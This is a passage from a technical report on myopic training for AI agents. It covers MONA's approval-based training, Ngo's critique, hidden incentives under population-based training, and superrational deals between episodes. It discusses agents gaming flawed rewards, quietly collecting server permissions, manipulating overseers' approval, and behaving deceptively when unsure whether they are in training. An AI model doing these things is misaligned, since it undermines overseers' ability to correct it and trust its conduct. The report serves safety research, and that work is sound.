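Using a frozen model removes the agent's reason to coordinate with its own later self, but gives it a reason to coordinate with the frozen model. In this report's terms, the approval is a leak, because later outcomes re-enter through A(i) even though gamma is 0 in the code. If the coding agent's overseer computed approval this way, and the frozen model did as well with server access as the agent would, access would earn 0.95 in approval and a total of +0.65, the same as in ordinary undiscounted training.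 If only a share of the approval came from runs of the frozen model, any share above 0.32 would be enough to make the total positive (own calculations). A partial leak like this puts quasi-hyperbolic weights on later rewards, as the previous section showed for a small long-run term in the objective.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The last column, which is my own reasoning, applies each one to the coding agent.

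| | How the overseer arrives at the approval | Server access earns approval if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | it would help the overseer do the job |
| 2 | Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | the overseer can see why it would help |
| 3 | Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or research team | the predictor expects higher scores, whether or not the overseer learns why |
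| 4 | Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or for real, and uses the resulting reward | the overseer's own work then scores higher, even if the overseer doesn't notice the reason |
| 5 | Lets the AI finish the task in a simulator | the AI scores higher in the simulator |
| 6 | Lets the AI finish the task for real and computes what ordinary training would | the AI really does score higher |

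The first method is the most restrictive, because it approves an action only if the overseer could use it. The second lets the agent go further, since people can often judge a plan they couldn't have carried out. The researchers expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they use it in their main experiments.

The third method makes the overseer depend on the predictor's motives. Traders in a prediction market on the loan task might correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning that the reward comes from using nationality. The fourth rules out hacks that the overseer would almost never complete, but the agent can still nudge the overseer into completing one by accident, as the frozen-model experiment shows. The fifth rules out only hacks that depend on something the simulator lacks, and the sixth is ordinary reinforcement learning.

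None of these methods stops the agent from acquiring server access if the overseer sees that the access is useful and approves. MONA restricts the agent to plans that make sense to the overseer, so an overseer who readily approves extra permissions will train an agent to collect them.

In practice, approval may not fit into a single row. A company might begin with human ratings, train a model to predict them, and then adjust that model whenever highly rated patches turn out badly. Each adjustment adds information about real outcomes, so after enough of them the approval model could resemble the sixth row more than the second (own reasoning). A reviewer therefore needs to know which data the company used to train and adjust the approval model, as well as which inputs the model uses to score an action.

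Heath tested how well a learned overseer works in the camera environment. He trained two classifiers on sampled actions, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as approval. The best run produced no hacking, but it produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this low rate to too little training, since that run used 1,536 training steps and the original experiment used about a million. An agent that usually fails to get any box into the hole will also usually fail to get two in, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The hacking classifier also needs examples already labelled as hacking, and MONA is supposed to help when nobody can supply them.

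### Looking several steps ahead

Between MONA and ordinary training lies a compromise in which the agent optimises real rewards over a window of M steps and relies on approval for everything after that. This is the rolling window from earlier in this report with an approval term at the end. (The formula that Farquhar and colleagues print covers one step more than the M in their experiments, where M = 1 means the present step only, so a reviewer should ask which convention a developer uses.)

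In the camera environment, longer windows made hacking more common but also helped the agent complete the task. The best window length depended on the quality of approval. With accurate approval, a one-step agent did well. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer window to do the task reliably, though there was usually a window length that gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer window, but it hacked less than it did with very noisy approval.

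The safe window also depended on how hard the hack was. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent had to use one, two or three of them to block the camera, and the more it needed, the longer the window could be before hacking appeared. Developers of a real system won't know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so they still face the problem of choosing a safe window, which the LCDT post raised.

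A window longer than one step also lets distant rewards back in indirectly. Suppose the window is two steps long and the agent's first action leads to one of two situations:

- In situation A, the agent can choose between 0 now and 1 at the third step, or 0.6 now and nothing after.
- In situation B, it gets 0.5 at the second step and nothing after.

At the second step, the agent's window includes the third step, so in situation A it takes 0 now and 1 later. Training for the first action counts only the rewards from the first two steps, which are 0 for A and 0.5 for B, so it favours B. If the agent couldn't get the 1 at the third step, it would take the 0.6 in situation A, and training would favour A instead (own example). The third reward determines which first action training favours, even though it is outside that action's window, because it changes what the agent does at the second step.

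Farquhar and colleagues call this coupling hard to predict but think it is probably more benign than optimising distant rewards directly. That seems plausible, since a distant reward can only affect behaviour through choices that later windows favour. The claim that "rewards after step M have no influence" therefore holds only for each action's own score, not for the trained policy as a whole.

A longer window doesn't reliably produce a higher total reward either. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with three steps and one choice at the start. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and ends with 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and ends with −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower one would produce this result (this report's illustration). The first agent prefers 1 to −1, and the second prefers −1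 + 10 = 9 to 1 − 10 = −9. Only an agent that sees all three steps chooses the upper path because its total is higher.

The same kind of luck can produce a hack. If the opening move happens to score well within the window, training will reinforce it, and the agent may then be close enough to the hack to find the rest, so the researchers couldn't prove that a window of M steps rules out hacks longer than M. They consider stumbling on a hack much less dangerous than searching for one.

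### Ngo's case against myopic training

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training would make agents much harder to train without a clear safety benefit. His arguments are still the best test of what MONA achieves. Farquhar and colleagues cite his essay and thank him for conversations about how myopia can fail.

Ngo first argued that myopic training demands more of the supervisor. In ordinary training, the supervisor only has to recognise a good outcome, and the algorithm works out which actions led to it. In myopic training, the supervisor has to judge each action in advance. To train a Go program this way, the supervisor would have to understand why each move was good, whereas ordinary training needs only the result of the game. Ngo concluded that the supervisor would have to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin.

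His next argument was mathematical. Let M(s, a) be any approval score for action a in state s, and define a reward

R = M(s, a) − γ·max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. Rearranging gives M(s, a) = R + γ·max M(s′, a′), which is the equation that defines the long-run value of an action under the reward R. A far-sighted agent trained on R therefore has the same best policy as a one-step agent trained on M. If planning ahead helps one of them score well, it helps the other too. Ngo concluded that a gamma of 0 in the training code is no reason to expect an agent that thinks only about the present.

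Ngo also doubted that myopic training would prevent manipulation. He considered an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time, gets approval for each paragraph, and plans to fill the book with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to imagine the rest of the book, and the imagined propaganda may persuade them to approve it. Ngo argued that a supervisor who can't predict the book in enough detail to be swayed also can't predict it in enough detail to train a good novelist. He thought the same was true of engineering, where a supervisor must know months ahead which nuts and bolts a rocket will need.

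The MONA paper proves that if approval equals the long-run value of the best policy under the original reward, MONA finds a policy that is also best under that reward. The paper presents this as a sign that MONA can match ordinary training. But if the original reward is flawed and the best policy under it is a hack, the same theorem implies that perfectly accurate approval recreates the hack.

The equivalence doesn't show that the two kinds of feedback are equally safe when people make mistakes. The reward R in Ngo's formula already contains a human judgement of every action. Developers usually write simpler rewards, such as passing tests or making a profit, and a flaw in a simple reward can build up over time. If a flaw lets the coding agent gain 0.1 on each of 19 later patches, ordinary training credits the opening move with 1.9. If an overseer mistakenly gives the opening move 0.1 too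 much approval, MONA credits it with 0.1 (own calculation). Defenders of approval feedback made a similar reply to Ngo at the time, saying that small errors in approval are less likely to encourage catastrophic behaviour. The reply works as long as the overseer's errors are independent of the agent's plans, which they aren't in Ngo's propaganda example.

When Filan raised the novel example with him, Lindner agreed that a policy of long-term manipulation could still be optimal under myopic training. He thinks training is much less likely to find it, because training improves a policy by small local changes and Ngo's story starts with an agent that is already planning to manipulate its supervisor. Filan responded with the example of an AI that makes chemicals and accidentally produces a slightly intoxicating one. The supervisor expects to be happy with the result and approves, and training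 then moves towards stronger versions without the AI planning anything. Lindner replied that the outcome is leaking into the approval here.

Lindner and Filan ended up nearly agreeing that MONA fails when overseers foresee that an action will lead to a high reward but don't foresee the bad way the agent will get it. If they don't foresee the reward, they won't give the action extra approval, and if they foresee both, they will disapprove. Lindner thought this combination unlikely outside special cases such as prediction markets. Filan's best counterexample is an agent that hands part of its task to something else that pursues a goal, like a program, a company or another person. The overseer can check that the delegate is pursuing the right goal without knowing how it will achieve it. Long tasks normally involve such delegation, so the dangerous case may be more common than Lindner expects.

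The researchers partly address the concern about how demanding supervision is. If approval is the long-run value of each action to some expert, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert by the original reward, because at every step it picks the action with the highest value to the expert. An agent that only imitates the expert can't improve on them. Lindner adds that he can recognise a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of.

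In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move, the 37th of the second game, that baffled expert observers. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Filan was less sure, because Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur and measuring how much better than the amateur it becomes. Lindner liked the idea, which would add a measurement to a disagreement that has so far relied on examples.

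### Limits, and where training is heading

MONA does not address hacking within a single step. In the coding task, some agents wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test, and the length penalty, rather than MONA, discouraged this. The researchers argue that single-step hacks are easier to catch, because the agent has fewer options and less chance to reach situations that people don't understand. The choice of step therefore matters. They define a step, such as one turn of a conversation or one web request, as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response it can react to. They recommend making steps as large as people can judge accurately, but safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm, though nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent.

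MONA also doesn't guarantee anything about the trained policy. It removes a reason for multi-step hacking that reinforcement learning would otherwise give the agent, but the agent may have other reasons. For example, Farquhar and colleagues mention that a model whose developers have given it a lasting character might pursue hacks that its training never rewarded. Carlsmith raises a related concern in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour during training to gain power. He thinks that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode, even if the training uses only short episodes to produce long-term optimisation. MONA's approval term may have this effect because it rewards actions for their expected long-term usefulness. In terms of the three premises set out earlier, MONA gives evidence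 that the training objective has a total future weight of zero, apart from leaks through approval, but not that the trained system decides with that weight.

In early 2025, the researchers also advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because it lowers measured reward and they thought people could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitor to find them all. The advice depends on how well people can detect hacking, so developers have to reconsider it for each more capable system.

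Training a chatbot on people's ratings of single replies is already close to MONA, because each reply is one step and the rating reflects what people expect to be useful. But Farquhar and colleagues note that developers increasingly train language models with reinforcement learning over many steps, which lets later rewards shape earlier actions. A developer who wants a myopic system may therefore have to start from a model already trained this way.

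One gridworld experiment gives evidence on whether MONA can undo that. The researchers used MONA to train an agent that already blocked the camera every time. The agent stopped blocking the camera and learned to push in a single box, in about as many training steps as a new agent needed. All three runs gave similar results. This shows that MONA can remove a hack as well as prevent one, at least for a small network with a nearly perfect overseer. A language model that had learned long-term goals could change its behaviour in the same way but keep the goals.

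## Checking for incentives that bypass the discount factor

Setting gamma to 0 stops one learning rule from crediting an action with later rewards, but other things also shape a trained system. Developers may train many agents and keep the ones with the best results over a month. An agent may treat its own choice as evidence about what its earlier selves chose. Training a language model to predict text also adjusts its computation on earlier words to reduce its errors on later ones. A reviewer who checks only the value of gamma in the training code will miss all of these.

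### Incentives that are present but hidden

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) starts from a news recommender that developers score on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by learning what its users like, or by changing the users, for instance by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper calls it *auto-induced distributional shift* when an algorithm's own behaviour changes the inputs it gets later.

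They describe an incentive for some behaviour in three ways:

- It is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's score.
- It is *revealed* to a learner that would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

The coding agent has an incentive to take server access because access raises later scores. One-step training is supposed to keep this incentive hidden but does not remove it, so a change elsewhere in the training process could reveal it even if the reward stays the same.

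It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an incentive is hidden. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too difficult to learn, or by chance. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### Two small tests

In the supervised-learning test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step and tries to minimise its squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for the current step is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds slightly more than 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the error at the next step (own calculation). A learner fails the test if it makes the worse prediction now to get an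 easier problem later.

The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against its own previous move. These are its rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent 0.5 more now and lowers its reward at the next step by 1, whatever it did at the previous step. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. An agent should cooperate if its weight on the next step is above 0.5 and defect if the weight is lower (own calculation). Cooperating counts as failure here because an agent with gamma = 0 should always defect.

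The basic agent in this test has a single adjustable number, its probability of defecting. It learns by REINFORCE, a *policy-gradient* method, which makes actions more likely when they earn high rewards. With gamma set to 0, it learned to defect. In the supervised test, ordinary gradient descent also passed. Both learners almost never picked up the behaviour whose benefit comes later.

### Selecting whole learners

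Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training* (PBT), an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, PBT replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The rewards and the inner learning rule stayed the same, with gamma still at 0.

Many learners now failed both tests. Failures were more common in larger populations (the researchers tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and with shorter intervals between selections. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate unusually often, and frequent selection gives PBT more chances to copy that learner before the inner rule trains it to defect.

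PBT has more influence than most methods for tuning a training process because it copies a learner's trained parameters as well as its settings. A developer who only searches for a good learning rate can't directly select learners that have begun to cooperate. The tests are also tiny. Nobody is likely to train a thousand copies of a large language model and compare them after every step, so a reviewer can't infer much from the failure rates about how often this would happen in practice. But the tests do show that a gamma of 0 inside each learner isn't enough to prevent these failures.

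The coding agent shows how the same thing could happen with more ordinary selection. Suppose its developers run several versions with gamma = 0 and keep the one with the best average score over n patches. A version that takes server access at the start loses 0.3 once and gains 0.05 on each of the other n − 1 patches, so it wins if n is 8 or more. The threshold is the same for an agent with a rolling window, but here the window is the number of patches over which the developers compare versions.

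If the developers compare only the scores on the last patch, they ignore the 0.3 that the version with server access lost earlier. That version scores 0.05 higher on the last patch, so they choose it for any n above 1 (own calculations). PBT in the two tests also judged learners by the final step of each interval. Here, selecting on a one-step score favours the long-term plan more strongly than selecting on the average does, though a reviewer might expect it to be the more short-sighted method.

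Selection can only choose among behaviours that some version already shows, so it cannot favour taking server access if no version does so. A selected version also need not care about the future. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma has one number and no goals, and PBT keeps the agents whose number makes them cooperate. Inspecting what the agent wants could therefore reveal no interest in later rewards, even though the agent regularly gives up reward now and gets more later.

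### Correlation between past and present actions

Population-based training (PBT) made agents cooperate even with an interval of a single step, so it couldn't have been adding up rewards over several steps. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between an agent's successive actions. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated at the last step too, so it tends to be in the row of the reward table with higher rewards.

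In their example, five agents cooperate and earn 0 until one starts to defect. The defector earns 0.5, so PBT copies it over another agent. At the next step, the original defector earns −0.5 because it is now playing against its own earlier defection, while the new copy earns 0.5. After that, both defectors earn −0.5 and the cooperators earn 0. PBT replaces the defectors one at a time, and all five agents cooperate again after the fifth step. I worked out the steps after the second myself.

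The researchers ran two further experiments to separate this effect from selection over a longer period. In one, they replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise total reward over the last T steps. This produced cooperation only when T was above 1, as expected if the longer period causes the cooperation.

The other experiment had no outer loop. It used *Q-learning*, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another at random. With gamma = 0, each estimate is the average reward that followed the action. In 3 of 5 runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

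This happens because the averages mix together rewards from different periods. Let a be the share of the agent's cooperative moves that followed another cooperative move, and b the share of its defections that followed a cooperative move. From the reward table, the average reward is a − 1 for cooperating and b − 0.5 for defecting. Cooperation therefore looks better whenever

a − b > 0.5

If the last move were unrelated to the current one, a and b would be equal and defection would look better by 0.5. But the agent tends to repeat its last move. When defection looks better, the agent switches to it and earns 0.5 the first time, then −0.5 for each defection after that. These losses lower its estimate for defection until cooperation looks better again.

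In the cooperative runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07, which implies a = 0.93 and b = 0.43. An agent with those shares would cooperate about 86% of the time (own calculation), consistent with what the researchers observed.

The effect was less common than the figure of 3 in 5 suggests. In a larger set of runs, 10 of 30 agents cooperated most of the time. Even this required giving the agent one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and setting its previous move to "cooperate". Without a start of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. But when cooperation took hold, it lasted through much longer runs of 50,000 steps.

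A theoretical result puts some limits on this behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that estimate the value of each action in situations where the reward also depends directly on the agent's policy. It proves that if such an agent settles on a policy and keeps exploring, every action it still takes must be the best one available given that policy. Against an opponent that uses the same policy, the agent can therefore only settle on a Nash equilibrium, which in a prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

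But the agent may never settle. Bell and colleagues also derive conditions on how often such an agent can take each action in the long run. I applied these conditions to this game, and they don't rule out an agent that cooperates almost all the time, with ever rarer bursts of defection. Their setting also differs a little from the test, where the reward depends on the agent's actual last move.

REINFORCE avoids the problem because it compares actions under the agent's current policy. That policy draws each move independently, so the previous move is equally likely to have been cooperative whichever action the agent takes now. Defecting earns 0.5 more whatever the previous move was, so the average update pushes towards defection (own reasoning). PBT compares agents with different policies, and Q-learning averages over times when the agent's policy was different. Both therefore credit a cooperative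 move with reward that came from earlier cooperative moves.

The agent in the test also can't see its own last move. If it could, Q-learning would keep separate estimates for each row of the table, and defecting would be 0.5 better in both rows (own calculation). A developer using a value-based method with gamma = 0 can therefore reduce this leak by showing the agent whatever its past actions have changed. That is easy in a game with two moves, but much harder when those actions have changed a company's software or a person's opinions.

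### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*. The developer trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that makes a sacrifice in one copy has moved to another by the time the benefit arrives, so a different learner gets it. If N is larger than the selection interval, no learner returns to a copy before the next round of selection.

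Now a defector in the prisoner's dilemma leaves the bad situation to its successor. If the others cooperate, the defector earns 0.5 at every step, and its successor earns −1 for cooperating (own calculation). PBT therefore copies the defector, which is what the designers want.

Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the same level as without PBT in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also made every Q-learning run pass.

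It did not work in a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article at the top of the page always increases that user's interest in its topic, and users become more loyal to the site the more they like the top article. The recommenders were small neural networks, trained in groups of twenty to predict clicks. Some groups also used PBT, which selected for accuracy every ten steps.

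The researchers designed the simulation so that users changed even without PBT. With PBT, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the site. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, PBT was associated with larger changes above 60% accuracy and smaller changes below it. Only fairly strong learners seem to have benefited from changing their users.

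Context swapping had no clear effect on these changes when the researchers combined it with PBT, and mostly slowed learning when they used it alone. They think the method doesn't suit this environment. As the audiences in different copies of the environment become less alike, a recommender that does well with one audience may do badly with the next. Developers would face the same difficulty if they rotated coding agents between companies, since working on each company's software would soon require different knowledge.

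The method also assumes that selection compares individual learners. Suppose a developer runs several groups, swaps learners only within each group, and keeps the group with the highest average score. Groups whose members all make sacrifices for one another will score higher than groups whose members don't, so selecting among groups restores the incentive (own reasoning).

### Deals between time steps

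An agent might also reach this kind of cooperation by reasoning. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses the button described earlier, which gives the agent +1 now and −10 in the next episode. A causal reasoner with gamma = 0 presses the button because it gives the next episode no weight.

If the agent presses in every episode, it gets +1 from the current episode's press and −10 from the previous episode's, for a total of −9 per episode. If it never presses, it gets 0. Every episode's agent would therefore be better off by 9 under a deal in which each agent doesn't press if its predecessor didn't.

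The agents can't negotiate, since the earlier episode is already over, but they may be able to cooperate without negotiating. They reason in nearly the same way and know this about each other, so an agent that decides not to press can be fairly confident that its predecessor decided the same. Cooperating on these grounds is known as *superrationality*. The agent refrains because its choice is good evidence that it won't suffer the −10 *now*, so it still gives later rewards no weight.

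The evidence doesn't have to be very strong. Pressing gives the agent a reward of 1, and a predecessor's press reduces its reward by 10. The agent refrains if pressing would raise its estimate of the chance that its predecessor pressed by more than 10 percentage points (own calculation). This condition has the same form as the one for Q-learning in the prisoner's dilemma, where the difference had to be above 0.5. The Q-learning agent reaches its decision by averaging past rewards, while a superrational agent reasons about its copies.

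Context swapping would not stop a superrational agent, because the previous user of the button would still be a copy that reasons the same way. Giving the agent a reliable record of its predecessor's choice might help. If the agent already knows whether its predecessor pressed the button, its own decision tells it nothing more about that choice, so it has no reason to refrain from pressing (own reasoning). Under some decision theories it would refrain anyway, because it would follow the policy that would have been best to adopt before learning anything.

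The post is more tentative about what real agents would trade. It suggests that the benefit might be continued existence, because an agent that isn't deceptive might face a large update in training. Another possible benefit is a small chance of deployment, which the agent might value very highly.

Not knowing the time can have a similar effect without any deal. In a second version of the example, pressing the button gives −10 to every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is on. If it assigns probability p to being past step 1,000, pressing is worth 1 − 10p, so it refrains when p is above 10%. If it knows only the run's total length, it would press in a run of 1,100 steps, where p is about 9%, and refrain in a run of 1,200, where p is about 17% (own calculation). Telling the agent the step number would remove this incentive, if it believes the number.

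The post applies this to an agent that can't tell whether it is in training or deployment. Such an agent might behave deceptively because it could already be in the situation where deception benefits it. The gain would then come in the present step, so a gamma of 0 would not remove the incentive.

In a related example, two short-sighted agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which the game has a 50% chance of swapping their actions. Each player then gets an average of 0.5 if only one defects, compared with 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. Each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does, because defecting is as likely to hurt the player who chose it as the other player.

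The post also describes an agent with two buttons. One ends the run and gives the agent +1. The other gives it -1 and gives the agent in the previous episode +10. If the agent suspects that it is a simulation its past self is running to decide whether to let it exist, it may press the button that helps its past self. Philosophers call this type of problem *counterfactual mugging*. The post uses it to show how a newly deployed agent might serve the aims of an earlier version because it thinks its existence depends on doing so.

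Finally, an agent could have no interest in the future and still refuse to press because its goal at each step is not to press. For any sequence of actions, some short-sighted goal would produce it, so a reviewer can't infer safe behaviour from an agent's horizon alone. But according to the post, goals like this probably won't matter much in practice, because training is unlikely to find a goal such as "do well in training" when simpler goals earn the same reward.

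### A decision theory that refuses to cooperate

The post suggests giving the agent a deliberately limited way of making decisions, which it calls "dumb decision theory". Such an agent would:

1. defect against copies of itself in a prisoner's dilemma;
2. try to cheat on deals with agents it can't communicate with, and be unable to commit itself in advance;
3. never reason about which of several possible situations or times it might be in;
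4. refuse counterfactual muggings;
5. never turn itself into an agent that breaks these rules, or create one.

Causal decision theory meets the first, second and fourth requirements, and perhaps the third. Pressing a button today doesn't cause anything in the previous episode, so a causal agent ignores the deal. But the post says the theory fails the fifth. On many problems, a causal agent does worse than an agent that accepts such deals, so it would have a reason to change itself into one.

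That argument seems to assume that the agent cares about later steps. If the change only helps with later decisions, a causal agent with gamma = 0 is indifferent to it, just as it is to a change in its horizon. Something outside the agent must therefore still protect the fifth requirement (own reasoning).

One commenter expected building such an agent to be about as hard as aligning one. He also thought the third requirement was too loosely stated, because an agent can be certain about where it is and still be wrong. It might wrongly believe, for example, that it is in a simulation. To avoid this, developers would have to give it specific beliefs about its origins, and he didn't think anyone could yet control an AI's beliefs that precisely.

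Another commenter was more hopeful. He argued that ordinary policy-gradient training rewards individual actions, so an agent that seeks reward should learn to defect in a prisoner's dilemma and refuse counterfactual muggings, as long as training includes such situations. He expected cooperation mainly if developers also selected between whole policies, as PBT does. The REINFORCE results support his view, though only for an agent with one adjustable number. Bell and colleagues' theorem doesn't show whether he is right, because it covers methods that estimate the value of actions, not policy gradients.

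The same commenter was less confident about the third and fifth requirements. He thought training would put little or no pressure on an agent's beliefs about whether it is in a simulation. He also thought long-term values might prevail in an agent that reasons at length, which would make it hard to guarantee that the agent never changes its decision theory. He assumed that the agent wants reward, but a deceptively aligned agent could learn to defect in every training example and still cooperate with its copies when its real goal is at stake.

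### How later words shape earlier computation

Language models can also bypass the discount factor in a way that involves no selection between learners and no reasoning about copies. Developers first train these models to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Most language models are *transformers*, which can use the internal results they computed for earlier tokens. Although predicting the next token sounds like a one-step task, training that reduces the error on token 50 can therefore also change what the model computes at token 10, if that would have helped.

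Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, compare two explanations for why models hold information about tokens they haven't reached yet. Under *pre-caching*, a model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it is no use for the next one. Under *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps with the next token, which also happens to help later. To tell these apart, they used a form of myopic training that stops errors on later tokens from changing earlier computation. If models trained this way do much worse than normal ones, pre-caching must have been important.

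They first built an artificial task where preparing in advance should help. At each position, the model receives a random number. It usually has to repeat that number, but with probability p it must apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results. This is much easier if the model computed the function for each number as it arrived. The table shows the error on this task. A model that always answers zero has an error of 1.26.

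| Probability p of needing the sum | Error after myopic training | Error after normal training |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.26 | 0.0074 |
| 30% | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 1% | 1.10 | 0.096 |

The normally trained models computed the function in advance, and the myopic ones did only slightly better than the model that always answers zero. At p = 0.01, there is about a 90% chance that any given result will never be needed (own calculation), but normal training still taught the model to compute it in advance.

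Wu and colleagues found much less pre-caching with real text. The breadcrumbs explanation fitted small models such as GPT-2 better. Pre-caching became more important as models grew, and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B. Pythia 2.8B is still small by current standards, so the trend matters more to a reviewer than the low level in GPT-2.

Blocking the influence of later tokens also doesn't fully separate the positions. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, as Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) point out in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. If training teaches the model to compute something because it helps immediately at position 40, the model may also compute it at position 10, where it is useful only later. They call this *circuit sharing*. To remove it as well, they used separate parameters for the early and late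 parts of a sequence.

In two artificial tasks, the early parts of the sequence were random, so certain information was useful only later. Models represented that information least reliably when the researchers blocked both pre-caching and circuit sharing, and more reliably when either one was allowed. On the harder task, which needs two stages of looking back, models without pre-caching failed to learn the solution at all. Token-level myopic training can therefore remove useful abilities from a language model.

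Rofin and colleagues also studied a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. For squares that didn't affect which moves were legal next, they estimated how much each route helped the model learn to represent the square. The 95% interval was 2.9 to 9.9 for circuit sharing and 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching. So much of what looks like preparation for later moves probably came from computation the model learned because it was immediately useful elsewhere.

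How far ahead a model prepares seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed a model's internal computation into a short code and measured how much information that code contained about the tokens the model later produced. The code was informative mainly about the next few tokens when the model generated strings from an artificial grammar, but it stayed informative about much later tokens when the model had to find a path. A reviewer who tested only tasks like the grammar one could seriously underestimate how far ahead the model plans.

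None of this shows that a language model makes sacrifices to influence the world. During ordinary pretraining, the text is fixed, so the model can prepare to predict later words but can't change them to make them easier to predict. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 forum post, calls such training "consequence-blind". The post adds that training stops being consequence-blind once developers train models on text that AI systems have written, because a model's outputs can then affect what it later has to predict.

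Planning ahead is therefore an ability, as in Hubinger's myopic imitator, and doesn't by itself violate the safety argument's assumption about discounting. But it makes incentives that bypass the discount factor more serious, because a model that already prepares many tokens ahead has less to learn before it can carry out a long plan.

### Links between episodes that should be independent

Many arguments for short horizons assume that nothing carries over from one episode to the next. One commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* found it strange that pressing a button could change the reward in a later episode. The reply was that this is the purpose of the example, since breaking the independence between episodes can reveal long-term behaviour.

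Deployed systems can break it in several ways. The coding agent might keep a file of notes between episodes, or work on software that nobody resets. Its developers might train the next version on its patches, or use a month of results to choose which saved version to release. The effects depend on what else the developers do (own reasoning).

Suppose the agent can spend time during one episode writing notes that raise its scores in the next. This creates an incentive for long-term investment. If the developers update the agent with a policy gradient that credits each patch only with its own score, the update discourages the notes, because writing them takes effort away from the patch. The incentive should then stay mostly hidden, as it did for the plain learners in the two tests. But if the developers then release whichever version did best over the month, they favour versions that write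 good notes, and also versions that quietly collect permissions.

Training on the agent's own output works in a similar way. A patch in an unusual style might make later patches easier to predict once it enters the training data. In the supervised test, the learner could also make its next task easier, and it learned to do so under population-based training but not under ordinary gradient descent. If an agent's outputs return as training data, a reviewer should therefore look for any stage at which people or programs compare whole versions of the agent, and check what period each comparison covers.

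Banning such comparisons would leave developers no way to decide which version to release. They could instead test every candidate from the same freshly reset starting state, without notes from earlier episodes, which would remove most of the advantage that a version gains from its own earlier investments. The test episodes should also be short, because a version can make an investment and benefit from it within one episode. If the developers counted every patch, a test of seven patches or fewer would not reward the coding agent for taking server access, but a twenty-patch test would (own calculation).

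## Measuring a system's time preferences

A reviewer who rules out every leak in the last section may still not know which discount function the trained system uses, and would have to estimate it from the system's choices. The usual method comes from psychology, where researchers offer people a smaller reward now or a larger one later and record which they take. Used alone, this method poorly predicts how a system will treat long plans.

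### What "now or later" questions miss

An agent's *indifference point* at delay n is the reward at that delay that the agent values exactly as much as 1 unit now. It equals 1/w(n), so an evaluator who measures it can calculate the weight w(n). The table gives the indifference points of three agents (own calculations).

| Delay | Exponential, gamma = 0.1 | Hyperbolic, k = 9 | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.1, δ = 0.99 |
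|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 100 | 19 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 91 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 901 | 27.3 |

All three agents want about 10 units to wait one step. An evaluator who stopped there would give them the same score, even though their total future weights W are 0.11, unlimited and 9.9 respectively. Varying the reward size at the same delay doesn't help, because it still measures only the first drop in weight.

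The largest offer also affects which questions can distinguish the agents. If the evaluator never offers more than 30 times the immediate reward, both the exponential and the hyperbolic agent refuse everything at delays 10 and 100, so only questions at delays 2 and 3 can distinguish them.

### A fuller protocol

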